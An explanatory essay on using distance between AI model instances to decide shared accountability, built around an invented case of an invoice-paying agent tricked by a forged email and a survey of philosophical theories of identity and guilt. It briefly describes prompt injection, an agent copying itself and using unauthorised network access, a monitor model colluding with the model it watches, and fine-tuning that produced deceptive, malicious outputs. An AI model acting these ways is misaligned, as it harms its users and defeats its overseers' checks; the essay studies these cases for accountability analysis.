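# Distance between instances of an AI model as a basis for shared accountability

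## Models, instances and what it means to share accountability

An AI model is a trained network, and an instance is one run of it, with its own instructions, history and random choices. A model usually runs as many instances at once. A company's chatbot, for example, may have thousands, each in a different conversation. When one instance does harm, someone has to decide what this implies about the others and who should answer for it. Both decisions depend partly on how alike the instances are. One way to express that likeness is as a distance, a number for how much two instances differ in their set-up, outputs or internal activity.

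Suppose a firm uses a thousand instances of one model to pay suppliers' invoices, one instance for each client. A thief emails one instance and asks it to change a supplier's bank details. The instance makes the change and sends the thief $40,000. The firm shuts that instance down, but the other 999 are still running. Stopping them all would leave the suppliers of 999 clients unpaid, possibly for no reason, but if they keep running, another may soon pay the thief.

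The right choice depends on why the payment happened, and the loss looks the same whatever the cause. Training may have left the model too ready to act on emails, in which case all 999 have the same weakness. The firm's instructions may tell every instance to update supplier details promptly. This client's inbox may have held an unusually good forgery. Or the model may refuse such requests 999 times in a thousand, and this was the exception.

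Experience with human wrongdoers is of limited help here. A person has one body and one stream of memory, so whoever does something wrong also remembers it. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems model their own identity, points out that AI systems differ because people can copy them, run the copies in parallel and roll them back to an earlier state. None of the 999 remembers the theft, and the firm could rewind the thousandth to before the email arrived. The essay concludes that notions such as intent and responsibility need careful translation before anyone applies them to such systems.

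### What goes into an output

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they do not change in ordinary use. Everything else reaches the network as its context, which is all the text available to an instance. The context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions written by the deployer (the company that puts the model into use). It then includes the user's messages, the results of tools such as a web search or a payment system, and the instance's own earlier output.

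*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Some layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and others process each position separately. The network then converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again. The network uses the same weights for every token, so an eleven-token text takes eleven passes through them.

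If *c* is the context and *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, then the probability of the whole reply is

P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

The weights determine every factor on the right. This gives an exact sense to the word propensity, the probability that a model in a given context behaves in a given way. The model's propensity to pay the thief in context *c* is the sum of these probabilities over every reply that makes the payment. (In a longer task the results of tools arrive between replies, and the sum has to cover those too.)

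Two instances of a model share its weights by definition. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, treats two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even where they behave differently. Instances of one deployment normally also share the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls. A fault in any of these reaches every instance that shares the faulty component. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the term "system factors" for causes like these, which stay the same from one use to the next. It gives two cases from 2025, one involving the weights and the other the system prompt, in which the fault was not confined to a single conversation. In April OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and made it excessively flattering, which the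 company attributed to several changes in training that had each looked beneficial. In May a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Ezell and colleagues contrast these with contextual factors, which are the task, the tools and the information in a particular use. One example is a customer-support agent that normally looks up a user's orders before giving advice, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of lookups blocks it. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. They warn that the line between the two categories can blur. The categories also do not quite match the distinction between what instances share and what they do not. If the thief wrote to all thousand inboxes, the forged email would be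 a contextual factor that a thousand instances share.

Instances can share history in a stronger way. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that anyone copying an AI agent has to choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. Copying the whole conversation creates a fork, where one history continues as two or more branches. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that two outputs of one model share activations (the network's internal activity) as well as text, up to the point where their contexts first differ. Putting a new system prompt in front of one copy ends this overlap, even if every later word is identical, because the network computes its activity at each token from everything before it. The post also includes shared memory. Two instances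 that read and write the same store of notes can have common knowledge and plans without ever having shared a conversation.

The random draws are what each instance ordinarily has to itself.

An instance in this sense is a running use of a model, not a machine. Beckmann and Butlin explain that a data centre may send successive steps of one conversation to different servers, and one chip may handle many conversations in parallel. Seizing the chip that made the payment would therefore achieve little. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) defines an instance as the base model plus a particular stretch of text at the start of its context. This gives the same count as counting running uses, except when two uses have exactly the same text so far. Those are one instance under this definition but two running uses, and their texts may soon differ.

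### One word apart

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) offers a simple illustration. Two instances of a model have the same context that ends with "Billy woke up in a". Each instance draws its next word independently. If the model gives "hotel" a probability of 0.9 and "spaceship" 0.1 (the numbers are invented), the chance that the instances draw different words is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18.

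Suppose two instances with the same weights and context draw different next words. Their weights are still identical at the next step, but their contexts now differ, so the network computes different probabilities for each. Words about luggage and breakfast become likelier in one, and words about airlocks in the other. Each new word joins the context and pushes the next one further in the same direction. A page later, one instance has written a holiday story and the other a piece of science fiction, even though just before the draw they were identical and had the same one-in-ten propensity to write science fiction.

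Most token draws matter much less. Bigelow and colleagues expected that swapping one likely token for another would usually change the wording but not the meaning, and they called the exceptions forking tokens. A forking token can change a factual answer. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state may begin by stating the current year. If it draws "2021", it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it draws "2024", King Charles.

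*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of how instances can diverge once they can act. Two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B, each asked to change a piece of Django, a widely used web framework, produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one went on with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run looked inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second looked through a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. After the first search, their contexts differed in what the tools had returned as well as in what the model had written, so the gap widened with every step.

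For this pair of runs, the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of token, to zero, so the software should always have chosen the most likely token, but the runs still diverged. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute such splits to small irregularities in the computing, such as rounding and the way servers group requests into batches. Whatever the cause, the practical consequence for the firm with the invoices is that another instance with the same weights, instructions and email might not have paid.

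### Three claims under one name

Shared accountability means treating the conduct of several instances as grounds for a single response or for holding one party liable. People who use the term may be making any of three claims.

The predictive claim is that the other instance, in its own circumstances, would do the same. If the claim were about exactly the same context, it would be almost trivial, since the same weights and context give the same probabilities (rounding aside). The blame claim is that the other instance is itself answerable for what happened. The principal claim is that some human or company answers for both instances. In law, a principal is the party on whose behalf an agent acts.

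Arbel and colleagues draw a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identification ties each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can aim penalties at the AI itself. This is close to the blame claim, but their case for it is about deterrence and does not require that an AI be conscious or deserve its punishment.

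The predictive claim can hold by itself. A second firm, unconnected with the first, might run the same freely available model under nearly the same instructions. Its instance would very probably pay the thief if it received such an email, but it hasn't received one. That instance has done nothing anyone could blame it for, and each firm answers to its own clients. The second firm would still be wise to act on the news, just as a driver takes in a recalled car without having had an accident.

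Blame without prediction is the situation of a lookout, who shares the guilt of a burglary though he would never climb through a window himself. Let another person's instance, one that has no access to any bank account, help the thief to word the forged email after learning what it is for. If instances can bear blame at all, this one bears some. But the payment is no guide to what it would do with an invoice, since it never handles one, and it has a different principal from the instance that paid. (Whether blame can pass between copies that were once a single agent is a further matter, which philosophers have debated for people who divide in two.)

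An employer is the ordinary case for the principal claim. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart may be liable if a manager ordered it, or if better selection or monitoring could easily have prevented it. Nobody infers that another employee would kill or is guilty. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for software in 2024, according to Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. By that reasoning, Air Canada would also answer for a second chatbot, even one built on an entirely different model.

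The predictive claim and the blame claim need different evidence, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, punishing one leaves both satisfied, and only a penalty on both will work. The twins look alike in both cases, but their goals are related differently. Arbel and colleagues caution that behaviour is an unreliable sign of how goals are related in AI systems. Two instances might behave similarly in pursuit of different goals, or differently in pursuit of the same one. A small distance between two instances' outputs can therefore be good evidence for the predictive claim without settling the blame claim.

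### The order of the task

The firm must first choose what to hold accountable, because it cannot count the suspects until it does. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and other companies' models join in. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the version recorded in the log. One could count the agent and its copies as eighteen suspects or as one. In the invoice case, the unit held accountable might be the model, a single instance, or all the instances working under one system prompt.

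Once the firm has chosen a unit, it can ask how much one payment should raise its estimate that another instance will do the same. To answer this, it needs a model of the evidence before it measures anything, because the model determines which differences count. Two instances may have had very different conversations but share the same weakness for forged emails. A distance that mostly reflects the conversations would put them far apart and mislead the firm. The firm needs to know what it wants to predict before it can sensibly choose whether to compare prompts, outputs or internal activity.

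The firm then investigates the incident itself. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. With these, the firm can rerun the model from just before the payment, with the email intact or altered, and see how often it pays. The firm also has to look for contact, meaning any channel through which one instance influenced another, such as messages or shared files. All this requires the firm to tell its instances apart in the records. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals for identifiers that would distinguish one conversation with a model from another, but says it is too early to know whether they will work at scale.

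The firm's findings affect which of the 999 instances it should stop. But it may not be able to wait for them, and a sensible operator might freeze all changes to bank details within the first hour. That freeze would rest on a guess about the cause, so the firm should revise it as the replays come in.

Responsibility comes last, because it depends on both the cause and who was in charge. The client will want to know whether the developer trained a model that trusts any email, whether the firm wrote careless instructions, and whether anyone could have caught the forgery. The distance between instances helps answer those questions only insofar as it helps find the cause. It cannot show who owned the instances or who had a duty to supervise them.

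## What philosophers say about responsibility after a person is copied or divided

Philosophers have argued about the blame claim as it applies to people for more than three centuries. Nobody has copied a human being or split one in two, so philosophers invent cases and ask what ordinary beliefs about guilt would imply in them. These cases raise two questions. If a person commits a crime and then divides, are both of the resulting people responsible for it? If one of them later commits a crime alone, is the other responsible for that too?

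In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper named Marta steals £50,000 from her employer on 3 March. On 10 June surgeons move each half of her brain into a separate new body, and each half happens to carry all her memories and her whole character. The two women who wake up, Ines and Joan, both remember the theft and have Marta's vindictive streak. They move to different cities and lose touch. On 20 September Joan burns down the employer's office, and Ines hears about it on the news.

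Most people would probably blame both women for the theft and only Joan for the fire. It is harder to find a consistent theory of personal identity that gives both answers.

### As far back as memory reaches

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defines a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places because it is conscious of its own thoughts and actions. A person therefore extends as far into the past as that consciousness does, whatever has happened to the body. For Locke, reward and punishment work through happiness and misery, and each of us cares about the happiness of the self that our consciousness includes. So it is just to punish someone for the past acts she is conscious of as her own, and for no others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, this ownership of actions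 connects identity with accountability in Locke's theory.

Some of Locke's examples come close to division. He compares punishing Socrates for thoughts he had while asleep, and knew nothing about when awake, to punishing one twin for what his brother did because the two look alike. He also imagines that a person's little finger is cut off and the person's consciousness goes with it, so that the person is now in the finger. If the body left behind acquired a separate consciousness, the person in the finger could not accept the body's actions as his own, and nobody could rightly attribute them to him.

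Memory seems to give the expected verdicts on Ines and Joan. Both remember the theft, and Ines has no memory of the fire. But if responsibility depends on memory, a thief who forgot the theft would not be responsible for it. Locke accepts this in principle. He thinks human courts may punish a drunkard who remembers nothing, because they can prove what he did but he cannot prove that he forgot it. At the Last Judgement, he thinks, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

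Division causes a worse problem, because it makes Locke's rule contradict itself. By that rule, Ines and Joan are each the same person as Marta, so they must be the same person as each other. Joan lit the fire, so Ines is the person who lit it. But Ines is not conscious of lighting it, so by the same rule she is not that person.

### Two men who remember being Guy Fawkes

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Problems of the Self*, argues that a person who takes on a dead man's character and apparent memories has only become like him. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up with a new character and claims to remember things he never did. All the claims that anyone can check fit the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. The same change could have happened to Charles's brother Robert at the same time. They couldn't both be Fawkes, because Fawkes would then be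 in two places at once and Charles and Robert would be the same person. Picking one of them would be arbitrary, since each fits equally well. The best description is that both have become like Fawkes. This is also the best description when Charles changes alone, because his relation to Fawkes is the same whether or not Robert changes too.

Identity is a one-to-one relation, but any number of people can make memory claims that fit one man's life. Claims that fit Guy Fawkes's life can therefore show that someone resembles Fawkes, but not that he is Fawkes. Williams concludes that personal identity always requires the same body.

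Robert Coburn replied to Williams with a case in which George vanishes and an exact double, George*, appears a moment later. Coburn thought we would rightly treat George* as George, and that much would depend on this, including whether to punish him for George's crimes. Williams agreed that much would depend on it, but used this against Coburn. He argued that if we can imprison a man because he is George, but not because he is exactly like George, some difference in the facts must justify saying one and not the other. Similar memories and character are equally good grounds for saying either.

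A more damaging objection is that bodies might split as well. According to course notes on Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999), if each half of a divided body could go on functioning, reduplication would trouble every account of identity over time, not just those based on memory. Williams had considered a man who splits like an amoeba. He answered that anyone who traces a body's path through space and time will discover the split, while someone who checks Charles's memories may never learn that Robert exists. The bodily test therefore still gives an answer, which is that neither resulting man is the original.

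On this view neither Ines nor Joan is Marta. Whether either of them is to blame for the theft depends on whether guilt requires identity. Win-Chiat Lee, in *Personal Identity, the Temporality of Agency and Moral Responsibility*, holds that it does. After a shooting, he writes, we want to know who among the people now living pulled the trigger. The law sometimes makes people answer for others, but Lee treats moral responsibility differently. If Williams and Lee are both right, nobody is responsible for the theft, and a thief can escape blame by dividing. It is also odd that Joan's survival should clear Ines, because if Joan's half of the brain had died during the operation, most people would say that Marta had survived as Ines and should stand trial.

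### What matters when identity fails

Derek Parfit built his case about division on the same oddity, but about survival instead of guilt. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, denied that the question "would it still be me?" must have a definite answer or great importance. A lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) sets out the steps:

1. You would survive if surgeons moved your whole brain into a new body.
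2. People have survived the destruction of half their brain, so you would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. Division differs only in that the other half survives too, and having more of you around cannot turn survival into death.
4. But the two resulting people are distinct from each other, and identity is transitive, so they cannot both be you.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit argues that if you were divided into two people, your relation to each of them would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival. Since that relation is not identity, he concludes that identity cannot be what matters. Copying raises a similar puzzle. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that a scanner destroys his body while recording a blueprint of it, and a machine on Mars uses the blueprint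 to build a replica.

According to Parfit, what matters is a relation he calls R, made up of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct connections, such as those between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of one lasting character trait. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these connections in which every link is strong enough. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being eight and have little in common with the child she was, yet be continuous with her through the years between.

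The obvious objection is that identity does matter. Someone about to divide may protest that if nobody alive afterwards will be her, she is going to die, which can't be as good as surviving. Parfit finds this reaction compelling but thinks we should resist it. Jeremy Byrd raises a further difficulty about guilt in *The perfect murder*. He argues that anyone who accepts R as what matters for survival must also accept it as what matters for moral responsibility, and that accepting both seems to lead to a contradiction.

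Later in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit extended the idea to punishment. He wrote that a convict deserves less punishment if he is now less closely connected to himself at the time of his crime, and may deserve none if the connections are very weak. One of his examples is a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl.

When Ines and Joan wake up on 10 June, each is as closely connected to the thief as Marta would have been without the operation. So both deserve what Marta deserved. If that was two years in prison, they now deserve four between them. But the employer should get back only the £50,000 it lost, however many people the thief has become. David Shoemaker (2007), in *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns*, argues more generally that responsibility, compensation and concern for oneself may each be related to identity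 differently.

Doubling the prison time may still seem unfair, because there was only one Marta at the time of the crime. Two burglars who break into a house together each serve a full sentence, but both of them took part.

### Two thieves all along

David Lewis would have said that more than one person existed before the operation. In "Survival and Identity", this count let him agree with Parfit that relation R (psychological continuity and connectedness) is what matters in survival, and still keep the common belief that identity is what matters.

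Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, treats a person as a long-lasting whole made up of brief stages, much as a train is made up of cars. A stage walks, talks and has beliefs, but does not last long. A person is a largest possible collection of stages that all stand in relation R to one another. Let S be a stage before the division, and S₁ and S₂ the stages of the two people afterwards. Then R holds between S and S₁ and between S and S₂. But it does not hold between S₁ and S₂, as Gabriel Uzquiano's lecture notes *Survival and Identity* point out. No single person can contain all three stages, so there are two people:

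C₁ = S + S₁  and  C₂ = S + S₂

On David Lewis's account, the two people who result from a division share the stages before it, as two roads may share a stretch before they part. Two stages belong to some one person exactly when they are related by mental continuity and connectedness. Lewis concluded that a person who cares about this relation and a person who cares about identity care about the same thing.

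Parfit objected that this gives the wrong person what matters. Suppose C₁ dies soon after the division and C₂ lives for years. C₁'s stage before the division is related by R to stages far in the future, but those stages belong to C₂, so they do not give C₁ the survival he wanted.

Lewis answered that C₁ could not have had quite that wish. The shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it cannot want something for one and not for the other. Its closest possible wish is "let us survive", which may mean that at least one of them should survive or that all of them should. C₂'s survival satisfies the first, weaker wish. Lewis compares this with a kind of insurance in Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which technicians record a customer's mind from time to time and play the last recording into a fresh body after a fatal accident. Anyone content with that policy mostly has the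 weaker wish. Lewis's reply rescues the common belief about survival only by replacing "let me survive" with a less familiar wish.

Lewis's account handles the theft better than it handles survival. On this account, Ines and Joan both stole the money on 3 March, because both existed then and shared the stage that took it, so neither inherits responsibility from a third person. The September stage that set the fire is part of Joan alone. The account therefore supports the ordinary verdicts even if, as Lee holds, people answer only for what they did themselves.

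A strange consequence of Lewis's view is that there was one thief in March if surgeons cancel the operation, but two if they go ahead. Parfit complains that Lewis calls what looks like one ordinary person two "only because of what will happen later". He compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. Baber (2024) proposes instead that there is one person before the division and two afterwards, both of whom "were" that person. On this view, there was a single thief in March, and both women can truly say in June that they stole the money.

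Lewis's point about shared wishes also applies to plans. If Marta decides on 1 June that one of the two women will burn down the office, she cannot make this decision on Joan's behalf alone, so it is as much Ines's as Joan's. Ines would have to answer for the plan. This still counts as inheritance, because the planning came before the division.

### Guilt without identity

Another way out is to deny that guilt requires identity. In "Responsibility without Identity" (2012), Shoemaker argued that a person is responsible for a past act only if it is her own in the relevant sense, but that she need not be numerically the same person as whoever did it. Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) argues that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be morally responsible for most or all of what we now call our past actions, because one can be responsible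 in several respects for an act one did not perform, such as by being complicit in it or liable for it. If Ines keeps the stolen money, there is a case for making her return it whether or not she is Marta.

Andrew Khoury separates responsibility at the time of an act from responsibility for it later. In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* he argues that later responsibility depends on psychological connectedness, although most theorists assume it depends on identity. Two people can be connected to the same act, so both women can be responsible for the theft without either being Marta, and the contradiction in Locke's rule doesn't arise.

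It also follows that Ines and Joan may not stay equally guilty. Suppose that ten years later Ines has repented and no longer has any of the attitudes behind the theft, while Joan is still proud of it. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, argue that blameworthiness can diminish with time. If identity were enough to preserve it, a person would stay just as guilty however much she changed. Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* also rejects the claim that repentance can never end someone's blameworthiness. On these views, Ines might have little blame left, while Joan might be nearly as blameworthy as she was at first.

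Someone may object that a reformed murderer is as guilty as he ever was, and that reform only gives us a reason for mercy. The disagreement matters more after a division, because if reform lessens guilt and only one of the two women reforms, they will be unequally guilty of a single act.

Unless responsibility fades in some such way, it can pass down a very long line of successors. In *Fission Theories of Original Guilt*, Nikk Effingham (2022) applies an assumption about division, which he calls "Successor Responsibility", to theology. If later human beings came from Adam by a kind of division, they might share the guilt of Adam's sin. On Khoury's view, a connection that weak would presumably carry no blame.

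### The argument from character

These theories disagree about the theft, but none of them implies that Ines is responsible for the fire. The best argument for sideways attribution is based on character. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that actions are fleeting and reflect on a person only if they come from something lasting in that person's character. On this view, we are really blaming Joan for her vindictiveness. Ines has the same vindictiveness from the same source, so if she would also have lit the fire had she walked past the office that night, she seems just as much to blame.

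The usual reply is that having a disposition is no offence if you don't act on it. Many people have a vindictive streak and control it. Ines has burned nothing, and until she acts on hers, there is no act to blame her for.

A second reply draws on Williams, who notes that two people have the same character only in the sense that their characters are exactly similar. They don't share one character the way two people can share a house. So if having the same character as Joan made Ines guilty of the fire, it would also make a stranger guilty who happened to be just as vindictive, which hardly anyone would accept.

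A defender could answer that Ines is not like a stranger, because she and Joan both got their vindictiveness from Marta, and Parfit's list of direct connections includes different expressions of one lasting trait. This helps only a little, because the trait connects each of them to Marta but doesn't connect Ines to the fire. She has no memory of the fire, and no intention of hers led to it.

Matheson describes historicism, the view that an agent's history partly determines whether she is responsible for what she does now. The usual evidence is a case in which Alice and Bob do the same thing, but Bob does it only after neuroscientists have tampered with his mind. Bob seems less responsible. Ines and Joan share their history up to 10 June, so historicism gives no reason to treat their inherited vindictiveness differently. But if someone tampered with Joan's mind in July, then under historicism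 she could be less responsible for the fire, without Ines being any more responsible.

The defender's last argument is that if Ines escapes blame only because she took a different road home, her innocence is a matter of luck. This is a serious point, and philosophers disagree about how much luck should count. But blaming her for Joan's act would make the problem worse, since her guilt would then depend on what somebody else did in another city. Khoury raises a similar worry in *Individual and Collective Responsibility* about holding an individual responsible for a group's past act. He suggests that such attributions involve an unacceptable kind of moral luck and that we should reject them.

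It would be more consistent to judge both women for their characters and Joan alone for the fire. Ines was just as vindictive on 19 September as on 21 September. In between, other people learned what that vindictiveness could lead to. Joan's act is evidence about Ines, and perhaps a good reason to watch her.

Ines could of course share the guilt as a burglar's lookout does, by supplying the petrol for instance, but so could anybody else.

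### What the split decides and what later change decides

Suppose Joan had lit the fire ten seconds after waking up, while Ines lay in the next bed. The two would have been almost exactly alike in mind and memory, but Ines would still not have lit it. The split alone is enough to make a later act belong to one and not the other, however small the difference between them, so Ines would be no more innocent if they had grown further apart.

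Who can inherit guilt for the theft also depends on when the split happens. Anyone who branches off after 3 March starts with Marta's guilt on every theory here except the combination of Williams's argument with Lee's. If Joan had split off on 2 March and Ines alone had stolen the money, the theft would be a sideways case too.

Change may affect how much of that guilt remains later. Lee makes this depend on identity, which doesn't come in degrees. Locke makes it depend on memory, and Parfit and Khoury on connectedness. If it depends on memory or connectedness, the relevant change is between each woman and the Marta of 3 March, not between the two women. Both might reform in the same way, so that they remain almost exactly alike and neither has much guilt left. Or Ines might reform while Joan stays as she was, so that the two differ greatly but Joan's guilt has not faded at all. The distance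 between siblings therefore cannot by itself settle how guilty either of them is.

### Copies of digital minds

Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, very tentatively apply this kind of reasoning to AI. We already hold people responsible for what they did at earlier stages of their lives. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI may likewise have collective rights and responsibilities, since they could be more closely related than distant stages of one human life.

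The comparison with a human life supports inheritance better than it supports sideways attribution. In a human life, responsibility only runs forward. Marta in April is responsible for the theft in March, but nobody would say that Marta in February was already guilty of it. Two copies running side by side are like Ines and Joan, and neither is a later part of the other. Bostrom and Shulman's examples are intellectual property and reputation, which a group can share without each member being guilty of what the others do. If one partner in a law firm steals from a client, the firm's reputation suffers and all the partners are harmed, but only that partner is guilty of theft. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply published online, finds some of the propositions too conservative and too anthropomorphic in general. The comparison with a human life may be open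 to the second criticism, because a human life has no parts that run in parallel.

Bostrom and Shulman's proposal about punishment doesn't depend on the comparison. A group of minds made willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would be hard to deter by punishing one member, as would the twins in Arbel and colleagues' example, who are content so long as either gets what she wants. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might then have to target the group's goal or whoever created the group.

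Creators may also deserve blame. According to Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, those who create a being are responsible for its actions to the extent that they control what sort of being it is. By that principle, a developer who deliberately made a vindictive mind and ran a thousand copies would share responsibility for any fire one of them lit, even if the other 999 were blameless.

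## Which unit to hold to account: weights, instance, persona or group

After Marta's operation, everyone can agree that the people who woke up were Ines and Joan. The firm with the invoices has no such agreement about who or what the candidates are. It could attribute the $40,000 payment to the model's weights, the conversation in which it happened, the character the model was displaying, or a group of instances that handle invoices together. All four descriptions may be true.

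Some writers on AI compare this with Pando, a stand of about 47,000 genetically identical quaking aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. A forester has reason to count 47,000 organisms, because felling one tree leaves the rest standing, while someone studying the roots has reason to count one. A tree can also share Pando's genes or its roots without sharing both. A cutting planted in another valley would have only the genes, and a branch from a different aspen grafted onto one of the trunks would have only the roots. The number of organisms depends on the purpose of the count, and the firm is counting in order to choose a response.

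### The weights

Two actions belong to the same model if the same weights produced them. But developers often make several models from one by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A firm might use one fine-tuned version to pay invoices and another to monitor the payments. These count as two models when deciding which weights to correct, but it is safer to treat them as one when considering whether the monitor will cover for the payer, because models with a common training history are more likely to share a hidden bad goal or recognise each other's signals.

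Holding the weights to account means retraining the model or withdrawing it. Retraining applies the fix to every conversation, including those at firms that never heard of the theft.

Several philosophers think the model is the wrong unit, because one set of weights can do very different things, such as bargaining for the buyer in one conversation and for the seller in another. David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a chatbot's user is not talking to the model. Beckmann and Butlin list his three reasons: a model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation as the user's partner seems to, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for a single description of its character to fit.

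Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) agree about the variation. They start from interpretationism, a theory on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them makes its actions predictable enough. They therefore look for units whose behaviour can be predicted from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that the instance is such a unit, because it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, as its developer intended, and also pursues whatever goals its prompt supplies.

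These arguments are about where to find a mind, or something like one, while the firm is looking for a fault. Weights can have a fault without having a coherent character, just as every car of one make may have bad brakes. Smolin and Wilder suggest a way to test for something narrower than a whole character. If a model acts as though it holds a particular belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many separate questions reasonably well. The firm could test the belief that emails from a familiar address are genuine. If it could predict from one number how all thousand instances treat such emails, the weights would be a sensible unit to hold to account for this theft, even if the instances behaved very differently in other ways.

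### The conversation

Most philosophers in this debate prefer a smaller unit. Beckmann and Butlin call it the virtual instance, meaning the model as it takes part in one conversation, and the firm has a thousand of them.

A conversation can change models partway through, as when some versions of GPT-5 automatically send different messages to different internal models. Chalmers therefore settles on what he calls a thread. By his definition, which Congdon quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), one instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversation history as its own context, and a thread is a series of such successors. The thread survives a change of model because the new model receives the whole transcript. Chalmers credits a thread only with "quasi-beliefs". A system, even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment, has a quasi-belief if its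 behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding belief.

Beckmann and Butlin think the thread view leaves out what happens inside the network. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors that it uses when processing later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model had written a word of the next line. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the stored vectors, which only the weights that made them can use. It would have to build its own from the transcript, and might well end the line with "habit". Moving to another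 server is less disruptive, because the same weights rebuild nearly the same vectors.

If a conversation changes models halfway, Chalmers counts one partner in it, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds in succession. Jonathan Birch (2025) argues that there is no lasting partner, because each step is a separate piece of processing and too little besides the transcript connects it to the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that a character arises between the user and the model as each anticipates the other, rather than inside any model. On their view, the character is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it makes the conversation much easier to predict. Several models could then sustain one character. Congdon doubts that even threads are unified. He expects that two models could take turns at every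 token and still produce coherent replies, in which case the only real unit would be the production of a single token.

This matters to the firm if one model accepted the forged bank details and another then took over the conversation and sent the money. Both steps appear in the thread's single history, which helps an investigator reconstruct the theft. But whoever retrains a model needs to know which one made the mistake, so the log should record which model took each step.

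The available responses are to end the conversation or return it to a point before the email arrived, but neither is enough if the cause lies outside the conversation. Suppose the instance that paid the thief also saved the new bank details in notes that all thousand instances read. Ending its conversation would leave the notes in place, and an instance that had never seen the email could send the next payment to the same thief.

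### The persona

A persona is a stable character that can recur in many conversations or change within one. Chalmers decides against using personas to tell individuals apart because they are less persistent than instances, though he grants that they are "more psychologically unified". Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously because of recent experiments on the inner workings of models.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model sometimes expressed contempt for humanity, recommended violence or gave deceptive advice when asked about things other than code, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. Later studies traced the change to persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Researchers can bring out a trait by adding activity along its direction,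 or suppress it by subtracting. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the capacity for malicious answers was already in the weights and that fine-tuning made it easier to bring out.

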